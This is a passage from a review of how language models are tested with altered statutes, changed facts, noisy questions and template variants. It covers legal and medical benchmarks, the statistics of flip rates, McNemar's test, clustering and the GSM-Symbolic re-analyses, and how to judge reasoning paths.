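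Research on applying statutes to facts started with real law. In 2020, Holzenberger and colleagues released SARA, a set of short tax cases with simplified text from nine sections of the US tax code. Some questions ask whether a provision applies to a case, and others ask how much tax a person owes. The researchers also translated the statutes into a logic program that solved the cases, showing that a computer could derive the answers from the rules. Language models of the time did poorly on the cases. LegalBench later included SARA among its tasks.

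Because SARA uses real statutes, a model can answer correctly partly from memory. Blair-Stanek and colleagues addressed this in 2023 by writing simple synthetic statutes that GPT-3 could not have seen in training. GPT-3 had beaten the best earlier published results on SARA, although its knowledge of the real tax code was imperfect. It did poorly on even straightforward questions about the synthetic statutes. GPT-3 is out of date, so the result is not evidence about today's models, but the method works with any model if the tester writes new statutes each time.

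Tests with invented statutes also need a control. A model might fail because the made-up terms confuse it rather than because it relies on recall. To check this, the tester can write the real rule in the same format with the same made-up terms. If the model applies that version correctly and fails only when the limit changes, recall is the more likely cause.

### Misleading documents in law and medicine

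*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) also altered legal texts, but marked a model wrong for following the altered version. A language model wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union legal act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its application. The acts date from 1953 to 2025. Seven models answered the questions without any documents, with the correct documents, and with altered ones. The altered documents had different details, such as dates, exceptions and the relationship between the acts, but did not directly state a wrong answer. The prompt allowed the models to disregard context that seemed incomplete, irrelevant or misleading.

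For comparison, the researchers used MedQA questions with background passages generated by a language model, again in a correct and an altered form. The table shows accuracy as a percentage.

| Model | Law: no documents | Law: correct | Law: altered | Medicine: no passages | Medicine: correct | Medicine: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
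| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 18.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 80.7 | 82.9 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 |

With altered documents, six of the seven models scored below the 25% expected from guessing on the legal questions. The documents must have led them to choose particular wrong options. Gemini scored 56.5 points lower with the altered documents than with no documents, so it had answered at least 56.5% of the questions correctly without documents.

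Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models trust false authority most readily in law. Their results support this for only three of the seven models, since the other four did worse in medicine. To measure how accuracy falls as more of the context is altered, they used GPT-OSS 20B, one of the two models least misled by the medical passages. They also conclude that larger models are more easily misled, but the legal scores barely differ within model families. GPT-OSS 120B scored 13.4% and the 20B version 13.7%, while the larger Qwen model did slightly better than the smaller one.

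A MedQA question describes the patient, so a reader can notice when a background passage conflicts with it, whereas the legal questions depend on the content of the documents. If an altered regulation gives 2019 as its last year in force when the real one gives 2021, a careful reader with no other source would answer 2019. That answer would be correct in a test with altered statutes, but here it counts as a failure. A tester can avoid this problem by telling the model which source takes priority, or by supplying both the real and altered texts with enough information to tell which one is genuine.

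### Inverted questions and missing answers

Molfetta and colleagues also made two format changes used in the medical tests. They inverted the question, so that the model had to select all the wrong options, and they applied the none-of-the-others substitution, which tests whether the model depends on recognising the correct option. The table shows the results as percentages for legal questions from MMLU, which the models answered from memory, and for the European Union questions, which they answered with the correct documents provided.

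| Model | MMLU law: original | Inverted | "None" correct | EU law with documents: original | Inverted | "None" correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 77.6 | 80.2 | 48.3 | 92.5 | 90.8 | 94.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 75.4 | 69.6 | 34.7 | 88.4 | 84.7 | 87.8 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 76.7 | 62.7 | 53.7 | 87.3 | 77.5 | 88.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 69.3 | 54.2 | 26.0 | 68.0 | 55.0 | 67.7 |

(These scores come from a summary chart. The study's detailed results give 46.4% instead of 48.3% for GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU with "none".)

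Inverting the question lowered the two weaker models' scores by 10 to 15 points in both settings but had little effect on GPT-OSS 120B. Removing the correct option lowered every model's score by at least 23 points on MMLU but had almost no effect on the questions with documents. The models may avoid "none" mainly when they are unsure, and choose it readily once a document lets them rule out the other options. But the two sets of questions also differ, and when the correct option is removed from a law exam question that asks for the *best* argument, the next-best option may still be defensible, as it is in medical exams.

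The pattern was similar in law and medicine for the two models with published results in both, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B. Inverting the question lowered their scores by at most 6.4 points in either subject. Without the correct option, Gemini's score fell from 87.3% to 51.8% in law and from 91.7% to 62.7% in medicine, while GPT-OSS 120B's fell from 77.6% to 46.4% in law and from 90.1% to 70.7% in medicine.

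The subjects differed more when the researchers hid the question and showed only the options. Gemini scored 65.4% in law, higher than on the "none" version, but 52.2% in medicine, lower than on the "none" version. Molfetta and colleagues take this as evidence that the models exploit the conventions of law exams. Much of the legal score comes from international law, where Gemini reached 84.3% without seeing the question. A model may recognise a correctly stated rule of international law as true without the question, so some of this score could reflect legal knowledge rather than cues in the wording.

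### Changed facts in criminal law

These tests all change the rule, the documents or the options, whereas *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, May 2026) changes the facts of the case. It uses 8,000 pairs of short cases under Chinese criminal law, built from templates for offences such as bribery, drug crime and traffic accidents. Each pair contains an original case and a changed version, and lists the articles of the criminal code that apply to each suspect in both. In one pair, the changed version of a bribery case adds an intermediary, a purpose for the bribe and the suspect's surrender to the police. The surrender makes Article 67 apply, which can reduce the punishment.

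All the published comparisons on these pairs use one language model, GPT-5.2, in four setups. When the facts changed the law that applied, GPT-5.2 named exactly the right set of articles in 69.1% of cases. Instructions to work through the legal elements raised this to 70.8%, and worked examples raised it to 73.6%. The researchers' system, LexGuard, reached 77.0%. It has GPT-5.2 argue for both the prosecution and the defence, then uses a logic program to check whether the extracted facts meet the conditions of each article.

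The comparison probably rests on far fewer than 8,000 pairs. A breakdown of LexGuard's results covers only 296, and LexGuard answered about 261 of them. Its average score on those answers is 80.9%, almost identical to the 81.0% that Chen and colleagues report for the whole test. If the other figures come from the same sample, LexGuard's lead of 7.9 points over plain GPT-5.2 amounts to about a dozen cases. Leaving out unanswered cases also helps LexGuard, because a user would count them as failures.

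The breakdown by type of edit is hard to use for detecting shortcuts. The applicable articles changed in 42% of cases with changes of expression and 55% of cases with added noise, though neither type of edit would seem to change the answer. This is probably because one case can combine several edits, as the bribery example does. To test whether a model had noticed the surrender, a tester would need a version of the case in which only the surrender changed.

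Chen and colleagues also report a score for whether a system changes its answer when it should, but the paper gives two definitions of it. One is the share of answers that changed at all, even to the wrong article, and the other is an average score on these cases. Exact match is therefore the safer figure, though it does not show how a system went wrong. Wrong answers that usually repeated the original articles would be evidence of over-stability, whereas a mixture of unrelated articles would suggest gaps in legal knowledge.

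### Questions from people without a lawyer

The facts in a benchmark question are usually complete and in a sensible order because a lawyer has arranged them. People who handle their own cases write differently. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, a workshop paper from June 2026, Lou and Shin argue that existing benchmarks therefore can't show whether models would help such people. At least one party had no lawyer in 27% of US federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019.

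Lou and Shin first changed 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark built from law school exams. They put a typing error in every second, third or fourth word by dropping a letter, swapping two letters or hitting a neighbouring key. In a separate test, they added sentences describing beautiful scenery. Some versions had 10 or 30 of these sentences before the question and the same number after it, while others had two between consecutive sentences and between the options.

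Lou and Shin tested GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, three small models from one company that are well behind those of 2026. Accuracy generally fell with both kinds of change, and the ranking of the three models shifted. More typing errors did not always lower the score. Lou and Shin present the results only in charts and draw no firm conclusions, which is appropriate for a test of 100 questions.

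Lou and Shin's own example shows that random typing errors can change the meaning. In a question about a property valuation "on demand of Katrina", swapping two letters changed "on demand" to "no demand". A similar error in "not" or in a sum of money could change the correct answer, so a tester should protect those words and figures or check every variant. Adding text about scenery is safer, since it contains no numbers or legal terms. But Lou and Shin also removed the line breaks from the versions with added text before and after the question, so a fair comparison also needs the original question without line breaks.

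Neither change tests the hardest part of these questions. A tenant without a lawyer may leave out the date on which the rent was due because nothing suggests that it matters. The right response is then to ask for the date, but a multiple-choice test that counts only correct options gives no credit for asking.

### Rules without a computable answer

Sums, dates and places of incorporation suit templates because the law attaches exact consequences to them. Much of the law uses open-textured standards, which require judgment about how a general word applies to the facts. A driver must take "reasonable" care, and a landlord may have to give "reasonable" notice before a visit. No formula turns the facts into an answer, and lawyers who agree on the outcome may still disagree over the reasons. Tests built from templates therefore overrepresent mechanical rules, and a high score doesn't show that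 a system can apply a standard. Chen and colleagues leave open-textured rules to future work.

Even the template for diversity jurisdiction avoids a judgement of this kind. A person's state citizenship depends partly on where they intend to stay, which courts infer from facts such as their home, job and voter registration. The template states the person's citizenship directly. A tester could replace that statement with the underlying facts, but would then need lawyers to decide the answer to each variant.

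LegalBench deals with uncertain answers in one task by counting votes. Crowdworkers read an insurance policy and a claim, and decide whether the policy covers it. Guha and colleagues accept an answer only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its share of the votes is at least 50%. Otherwise they label the claim "ambiguous". In one ambiguous example, a policy excludes identity theft "connected with the policyholder's business", and hackers steal a car salesman's details through his home network. The resulting answer key records how ordinary people read the policy, and a court might read it differently. The label also depends on the number of voters, so a 70% majority is ambiguous with ten voters but clear with a hundred.

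A tester can still use controlled changes without knowing the exact legal threshold. Suppose a question asks whether a landlord's routine inspection was reasonable, and the tester changes the notice given to the tenant from ten minutes to two hours, one day, three days and a week. Lawyers may disagree about two hours, but if all other facts stay the same, longer notice should never turn a reasonable visit into an unreasonable one. This is a version of CheckList's directional expectation test. A system that accepts one day's notice but rejects three days' has made a mistake, whatever the correct threshold is. Lawyers can also label the clearest cases at each end, so that a system can't pass by always giving the same answer. A system that passes both checks has applied the standard consistently, though its threshold may still differ from the one courts use.

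## Measuring the effect and its uncertainty

After a system has answered the original questions and their variants, the tester has to summarise the table of right and wrong answers and then estimate how much of the result could be due to chance. The same methods apply whether the questions concern maths, medicine or law.

### Three summaries of the same answers

In this constructed example, a system answers five questions and four variants of each.

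| Question | Original | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | right |
| B | right | right | right | right | right |
| C | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| D | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| E | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong |

The accuracy change is the accuracy on the variants minus the accuracy on the originals. The system gets 13 of 20 variants right (65%) and 4 of 5 originals right (80%), so the change is −15 percentage points.

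The flip rates come from pairing each variant with its original, which gives 20 pairs. A flip from right to wrong is a loss, and a flip from wrong to right is a gain. Questions C and D produce five losses between them, and question E produces two gains. As shares of all pairs, these are 25% and 10%, and the difference between them is the accuracy change:

accuracy change = gain rate − loss rate = 10% − 25% = −15 points

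Three losses and no gains would also give −15 points. A tester can also divide the losses by the 16 pairs in which the model answered the original correctly, which gives 31% instead of 25%. Either rate is acceptable if the tester states which one they used.

The all-variants-correct score is the share of questions for which the system answers every variant correctly. Here only questions A and B qualify, so the score is 40%. With Variant 1 alone, it would be 60%. Adding variants can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. Some benchmarks, such as ReMedQA, also require a correct answer to the original question.

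### Testing whether a drop could be chance

In the MedQA test by Bedi and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 answered 63 of 68 questions correctly before the none-of-the-others substitution and 57 after it. The usual way to check such a drop is McNemar's test, which ignores the questions that stayed right or stayed wrong and looks only at the flips. If the edit has no effect, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if that were true. For b losses and c gains, with b larger than c and n = b + c, the exact two-sided value is

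p = 2 × [C(n, b) + C(n, b + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k flips out of n. With six losses and no gains, this is 2 × 1/64 = 0.031. With eight losses and two gains, it is 2 × (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024 = 0.109.

The totals for DeepSeek-R1 allow six possible splits. There can be at most five gains, because the model got only five originals wrong.

| Losses | Gains | Exact p |
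|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.109 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.146 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.180 |
| 11 | 5 | 0.210 |

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05. Only the first split meets that standard, so the totals alone don't show whether DeepSeek-R1's drop is significant. They do show that the larger drops of the other five models in the study are significant. Even the least favourable split for o3-mini, 14 losses and three gains, gives p = 0.013.

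A low p-value doesn't show what caused a drop, because either a memorised answer or a general tendency to avoid "none" would produce the drop.

### Control runs on unchanged questions

McNemar's test compares losses with gains, but many reports give only the losses. To interpret a loss rate, the tester needs to know how many answers would have changed without any edit.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, independently on every run. On the first run it gets about 90 right. On the second run, with the same questions, it gets about nine of those 90 wrong and about nine of the other ten right. Accuracy is still about 90%, but the model now misses about 10% of the questions it first answered correctly, even though the questions did not change.

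Another model with 90% accuracy might always answer 80 of the questions correctly and have a 50% chance on each of the other 20. It would get about ten of those 20 right on the first run and lose about five of them on the second, which is 5.6% of its 90 correct answers. The two models have the same accuracy but different background loss rates, so the tester has to measure the rate by running the original questions again.

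The control loss rate is the baseline for the variants. If the first model loses 16 of its 90 successes on the variants and 9 on the repeat, only the difference of 7 is evidence of an effect.

Some models can run with greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token, so the same prompt normally produces the same answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues used this setting for GSM-Symbolic, except with o1-mini and o1-preview, whose answers to the same prompt varied. Repeating a run with greedy decoding shows few flips or none, but any trivial edit might still change the answer. A better control for greedy decoding is therefore an edit with no relevant content, such as the meaningless filler that Zhang and colleagues used.

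### Keeping only the questions a model got right

Many tests keep only the original questions that a model answered correctly, because only those answers can go from right to wrong. This selection causes a drop in the score even if the change to the input has no effect, because the model got some of the kept questions right by luck and will get some of those wrong the next time. The score on the kept set starts at 100%, and no gains can offset the losses because the selection removed every question on which the model could have improved.

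The size of this artificial drop depends on the model. If a model has the same chance of success on every question, repeating the unchanged questions would lower the score on the kept set by 10 points for a model with 90% accuracy and by 40 points for one with 60% accuracy. The weaker model would look much more fragile even though no questions had been edited.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a tester keeps the 90% model's correct answers and then asks each question five more times, the chance of at least one error on a given question is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The automated medical test by Pan and colleagues began with 100 correct answers and allowed up to five rounds of edits, so its failure rates need a control that repeats the unedited questions the same number of times.

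The simplest remedy is to keep all the questions. A tester who needs to select questions can use one run to choose them, then run the original versions again to set the baseline. The tester compares scores on the variants with this baseline, which will be below 100%.

### Many variants from few templates

A model that solves one variant of a template is likely to solve the next, so 50 variants of one problem contain much less information than 50 separate problems. Statisticians call this clustering. If each template has m variants and the right-or-wrong results within a template have correlation ρ, then N variants are worth about

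N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent questions. A correlation of 0 means that variants of the same template are no more alike than any other questions, and 1 means that a model gets all of them right or all of them wrong.

GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 variants, 50 from each of 100 templates. If results on variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.4, the full set estimates accuracy about as precisely as 5,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.4) = 243 independent questions. For a model with 90% accuracy, the standard error, which measures how far a score typically differs from its true value by chance, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / n). It is 0.4 percentage points for n = 5,000 but 1.9 for n = 243, so accounting for the correlation widens the 95% confidence interval from about ±0.8 to ±3.8 percentage points.

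Adding variants to the same templates hardly helps, as the table shows for the same correlation.

| Templates | Variants of each | Total variants | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 217 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 243 |
| 100 | 500 | 50,000 | 249 |
| 200 | 25 | 5,000 | 472 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 1,923 |

The originals limit the precision even more because there is only one per template. A score of 90% on 100 originals has a standard error of 3 points. Comparing each original with its own variants cancels some of the differences in difficulty between templates. If an original has the same correlation of 0.4 with its variants, the standard error of the accuracy change is about 2.3 points. With this design, a drop of less than about 4.6 points would be hard to distinguish from chance, however many variants the program generated.

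### How the GSM-Symbolic results were first tested

Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test to compare each model's 50 scores on the sets of variants with its single score on the originals. They report a significant difference for the great majority of models, but not for Llama3-8B or GPT-4o.

This test treats the score on the originals as exact. Gemma2-9B scored 87% on the originals and averaged 79.1% on the variants, a gap of 7.9 points. Its scores on the 50 sets of variants had a standard deviation of 2.99 points, so the standard error of the average is 2.99/√50 = 0.42 points, and the gap is 19 times that. But the 87% is based on 100 answers and has a standard error of 3.4 points, so the gap is only a little over twice the standard error of the original score.

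In their critique, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov allowed for this uncertainty. They didn't have the results for individual questions, so they couldn't pair originals with variants. They used Fisher's exact test, which compares two separate sets of answers, and found significant differences for four of the 25 models. Gemma-7B, Phi-2 and an early Mistral model did worse on the variants, while Llama3-8B did better.

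Two of those four results probably come from apparent copying errors in the published variant scores. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7B have identical variant scores, as do those of Llama3-8B. When other researchers reran the models in 2026, Gemma-7B scored almost the same on originals and variants, and Llama3-8B did worse on the variants rather than better.

The critics also tested the models together. They used only one model from each of seven families, because related models are not independent evidence. Their test accounted for both the direction and the size of each change. The p-value was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest. The critics call this weak evidence of an overall decline.

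### Variation between sets

Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the variation between sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. The ICLR Blogposts critique points out that a model that sometimes makes arithmetic errors will score differently on different sets anyway. If Gemma2-9B had an independent 79.1% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.791 × 0.209) = 4.1 points. The best and worst of 50 such sets would typically differ by about 18 points. The actual gap was just over 12 points, which is smaller because every set uses the same 100 templates, with the same mix of easy and hard problems.

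The same formula predicts more variation as accuracy falls towards 50%. The critics use this to explain the wider spread of scores on the versions with extra clauses, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had attributed to harder pattern matching. This does not fully explain the results for Phi-3.5-mini, whose scores with two extra clauses averaged 44.8% with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The formula gives only 5.0 points for sets of 100 questions, though smaller sets could account for the difference.

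The critics' other objection is that the variants use larger numbers than the original problems. In the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print as their example, the total number of toys is 62 in the original problem and 100 to 500 in the variants. The answer is 14 in the original and between 85 and 200 in the variants. The critics measured how often two small models made mistakes when adding numbers of different lengths, then estimated each model's chance of getting all three of the template's calculations right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original, a difference of 4.5 points, compared with the model's total drop of 5.9 points on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama3-8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. One template can't establish how much of the overall drop comes from larger numbers, but these results were a good reason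 to check the other templates.

In their revised paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues say they don't think extensive statistical testing would add much to their work. That is hard to accept for small drops, since their interpretation depends on the drops being real. The drops were much larger when irrelevant clauses were added, and the critics' analysis also found these significant for every model. This rules out chance, but ambiguity in the added clauses could still explain them.

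### The 2026 re-analysis

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the 25 models on the 100 originals and 5,000 variants, leaving out the four OpenAI models and one that they couldn't get to work. This gave them a result for every question, so they could compare each original with its own variants.

They used a mixed model, a kind of regression that allows some templates to be harder than others:

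ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + b × Variant + u

Here p is the probability of a correct answer. Variant is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, so b measures the effect of being a variant. The term u differs by template and represents how easy each one is for the language model. In statistical software notation, the formula is Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id), where Id identifies the template.

Raising e to the power b gives an odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means variants are as hard as originals, and a ratio below 1 means they are harder. For phi-2 the ratio was 0.23. If phi-2 has a 50% chance of solving an original, its odds are 1, and its odds of solving a variant are 0.23. Those odds are equivalent to a probability of 0.23/1.23, or about 19%.

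Długosz and colleagues measured the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They fitted the regression 2,000 times for each language model, each time on 100 templates drawn at random with repeats allowed. They kept each original together with its variants to account for the clustering, which was strong. If phi-2 has a 50% chance of answering correctly on one template, it has a 92% chance on a template one standard deviation easier and an 8% chance on a template one standard deviation harder. By a rough calculation, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 between right-or-wrong results, so the 0.4 in the earlier example is realistic.

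Accuracy was lower on the variants for 19 of the 20 models, but the difference was significant for only eight. The first version of the paper, which used a single fit per model, reported significant differences for ten, or half. One of the two additional fits had failed to converge on a stable solution. The bootstrap results in the revised paper are more reliable.

The eight may still include false positives, because 20 separate tests should produce about one p-value below 0.05 by chance even if no model has a real difference. The Holm-Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19 and so on. After the correction, only phi-2's difference remained significant.

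The opposite mistake is to treat the other 12 models as unaffected. The estimated odds ratio for the largest of these, Gemma2-27B, was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 1.81. This interval is compatible with a large decline, no change or an improvement.

### How much larger numbers explain

Długosz and colleagues then compared all the whole numbers written as digits in the two sets of questions. The numbers tend to be larger in the variants. Where the two cumulative distributions differ most, the one for the variants is 12 percentage points lower, a far larger gap than chance would produce.

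To allow for this, they scored each question on the size of its numbers by adding up their base-10 logarithms. The original shrimp problem has the numbers 6, 30, 10 and 90, so its score is 0.78 + 1.48 + 1.00 + 1.95 = 5.21. The variant with 12, 20, 15 and 180 scores 5.81. They then added this score to the regression and re-estimated the effect of being a variant. An asterisk marks the effects that were still significant.

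| Model | Originals | Variants | p | Odds ratio | Odds ratio allowing for number size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | < 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.31* |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.013 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Gemma2-9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.024 | 0.43 | 0.40* |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.026 | 0.49 | 0.45* |
| Gemma-2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.030 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
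| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.042 | 0.47 | 0.49* |
| Gemma-7B, instruction-tuned | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.043 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

After allowing for number size, the effect was no longer significant for four of the eight models, and Długosz and colleagues conclude that larger numbers account for it in those models. The odds ratios support a weaker conclusion. On the regression's log-odds scale, the adjustment removed about half of the estimated effect for Phi-3.5-mini, but only about a fifth for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B. Gemma-2B's p-value rose from 0.030 to 0.081, which crosses the conventional threshold but doesn't show that the effect has gone. The score also leaves out fractions, decimals and the type of calculation, so it may miss some of the arithmetic difficulty.

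### The same questions with other prompts

In the original prompt, the solution to each worked example starts with "Let's think step by step". Długosz and colleagues rewrote the solutions in four ways for the eight models with a significant drop. One version rewords them. Another arranges them under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The last two, one plain and one structured, replace the solutions with short Python programs, so that the model writes a program and a computer does the arithmetic. The table shows the accuracy change in points, with an asterisk for significant changes.

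| Model | Original prompt | Reworded | Structured | Code | Structured code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | −20.3* | −8.0* | −17.0* | +3.6 | −2.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −7.6* | −0.2 | −0.8 | −4.4* | −2.9 |
| Gemma2-9B | −7.9* | −5.5 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −0.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | −8.5* | −0.3 | −5.8 | +2.4 | −2.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | −7.6* | −4.4 | −2.8 | +7.1 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-2B | −7.0* | −10.1* | +2.5 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
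| Mathstral-7B | −6.9* | −4.3 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +1.6 |
| Gemma-7B, instruction-tuned | −8.2* | +0.6 | −0.7 | −6.4 | −2.4 |
| Average | −9.2 | −4.0 | −3.2 | +0.4 | −1.3 |

The selection effect again explains some of this shrinkage. The researchers chose these models because their drops were large with the original prompt, so smaller drops were likely in any second test. The other 12 models would have made a useful comparison.

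The results for phi-2 are the most informative. With the plain code prompt, its score rose from 39.7% to 66.6% on the variants but only from 60% to 63% on the originals. If the model had relied on memorised solutions and the new format had disrupted them, its score on the originals should have dropped. The pattern fits trouble with arithmetic much better, as Długosz and colleagues also conclude.

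The suggested explanation for Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B is patterns learned in training. This was reached by elimination, since the effect was significant only with the original prompt and number size didn't explain it. Gemma2-9B still lost 5.5 points with the reworded prompt, so the effect may have become harder to detect in that format without disappearing. Llama-3-8B often gave no answer with the reworded and structured prompts, and its score on the original questions fell from 55% to 21% and 16%. Its smaller drops between original questions and variants under those prompts therefore give little information about how it handles variants.

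### What remains of the original claim

The direction of the effect has held up better than its size. In the re-run, scores dropped by an average of 5.3 points on the variants, and all but one of the 20 models scored lower. If the models were independent, this would be very strong evidence that the variants were harder for them, but many of the models are related and all of them answered the same 100 originals. If those originals are slightly easier than their variants, for example because they use smaller numbers, every model's score will tend to fall. The variants were probably a little harder for these models, and contamination may have contributed to the drop, but we can't separate the causes with these data.

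The drops do not establish the stronger claim that the models lack genuine reasoning. For most individual models, the drop could be due to chance. It is clearest in phi-2, where arithmetic is the most likely cause. The variation between sets doesn't support the claim either, since chance alone would produce more variation than was observed.

Even the basic scores are uncertain. Gemma2-2B scored 46% on the originals in the first study but 24% in the re-run. That 22-point difference is larger than the gap between originals and variants for any model in the re-run. Długosz and colleagues suspect that the two studies used different versions of the models or slightly different prompts. The re-run tested only small, old models, with at most 27 billion parameters, so the results don't show how current systems would perform.

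### What a report should contain

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tested four newer models on changed versions of the same 100 original questions. The study reports that 4,473 of 5,673 variants passed its checks, and its baseline is the average of three runs on the unchanged questions. But its tables have no confidence intervals, which matters for the collapse point, the lowest of five severity levels at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its baseline.

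For GPT-4o mini, with a baseline of 89.3%, the limit is 71.4%. Suppose its true accuracy at some level is 75% and the level has 120 questions, which is about the average for one of the seven types of change. The standard error is 4 points, so the measured accuracy would fall below the limit about 18% of the time. Each model has 35 combinations of type and level, so some of the reported collapse points could be due to chance.

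A reader can judge a result if the report includes the following.

- The number of originals, templates and variants, with the number discarded and the reasons.
- For each kind of change, the number of pairs that stayed right, stayed wrong, were lost and were gained. These four counts give the accuracy change and both flip rates, and they allow McNemar's test when each original has one variant.
- The loss and gain rates in a control run, with the number of runs.
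- Any rule for choosing questions or models, and whether the choice used the same answers as the result.
- Confidence intervals that keep variants of the same template together, and the number of significance tests carried out.
- A comparison of the originals and variants on features that affect difficulty, such as the size of the numbers and the length of the text.
- The exact model version, prompt, decoding setting and method of extracting answers.
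- Every individual answer, labelled by question and template.

The last item would have saved a lot of work on GSM-Symbolic. Without the individual answers, the 2025 critics had to use a test that doesn't pair the questions, and Długosz and colleagues had to run the models again. They estimate that their full set of experiments took about 1,000 GPU-hours.

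## Deciding what counts as a correct reasoning path

Flip rates and confidence intervals describe a system's answers, not how it reached them. Many researchers therefore grade the chain of thought too, and look for a correct reasoning path from the facts and rules to the answer. That phrase can mean three things:

- a valid justification, in which the steps are true and together support the answer;
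- the expert's route, in which the steps are those a competent professional would take;
- the actual process, in which the steps are those that produced the model's answer.

A system can satisfy any one of these without the others. In the constructed example below, three systems answer the MedQA question about the 27-year-old man. All three choose chlamydia only because they associate it with unprotected sex, but explain the choice differently. We assume that a doctor would start from the history and the urine findings, not the list of options.

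| Written explanation | Valid justification | Expert's route | Actual process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lupus rarely causes pain on urination, tuberculosis develops more slowly, and syphilis usually starts with a painless sore. That leaves chlamydia. | Yes | No | No |
| He has new pain on urination after unprotected sex, and white blood cells in his urine. Nothing grows in culture because chlamydia is a virus. | No | Yes | No |
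| Questions that mention unprotected sex usually have the answer chlamydia. | No | No | Yes |

The explanation that follows the doctor's route contains a false step, because chlamydia is a bacterium. (It doesn't grow in a routine culture because it multiplies only inside living cells.)

To tell whether a system used a shortcut, we need to know how it actually reached its answer. A reader can judge only the justification and the route given in the explanation. Testing whether the written steps match how the system actually reached its answer takes a separate experiment.

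### Why arithmetic hides the problem

In the original shrimp problem, most solvers would add 15 minutes of peeling to 30 minutes of frying. They could also work out the frying time first, or add the 1/6 minute it takes to peel one shrimp to the 1/3 minute it takes to fry it, then multiply the resulting 1/2 minute by 90 shrimps. All three solutions give 45 minutes, but the last never contains the figures 15 and 30, so a grader who searched for them would reject it.

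The template's formula determines which four quantities a solution must use, but not how the steps are ordered or grouped. This is usually enough, because a program can check each equation wherever it appears in the solution. A program can't check a step such as "this rash looks like shingles" in the same way, because it contains no equation.

### Several valid paths in medicine

Shingles typically causes a band of painful blisters on one side of the body. One physician may recognise it at a glance, while another reaches the diagnosis by ruling out a contact allergy, insect bites and other infections. Both have good grounds for the diagnosis, but the first has hardly any steps to write down.

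*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes medical reasoning as a cycle. The reasoner proposes diagnoses that could explain the initial findings, works out what each one predicts or which test would distinguish them, and combines the evidence to find the most probable. This fits diagnosis by elimination well, but a grader who expects to see the whole cycle will mark down diagnosis by recognition.

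Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) write in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* that clinical reasoning has no agreed definition that would settle which reasoning paths are correct, and that decisions about tests and treatment often allow more than one defensible plan.

In *RxEval*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a test from hospital records in which a model chooses a patient's next drugs, with the dose and route. They note that free-text answers would be hard to mark. A doctor might reasonably give either metoprolol or carvedilol for heart failure, but a model that named the one not in the record would lose the point. They therefore wrote 1,547 multiple-choice questions, in which the correct options are the drugs the hospital prescribed.

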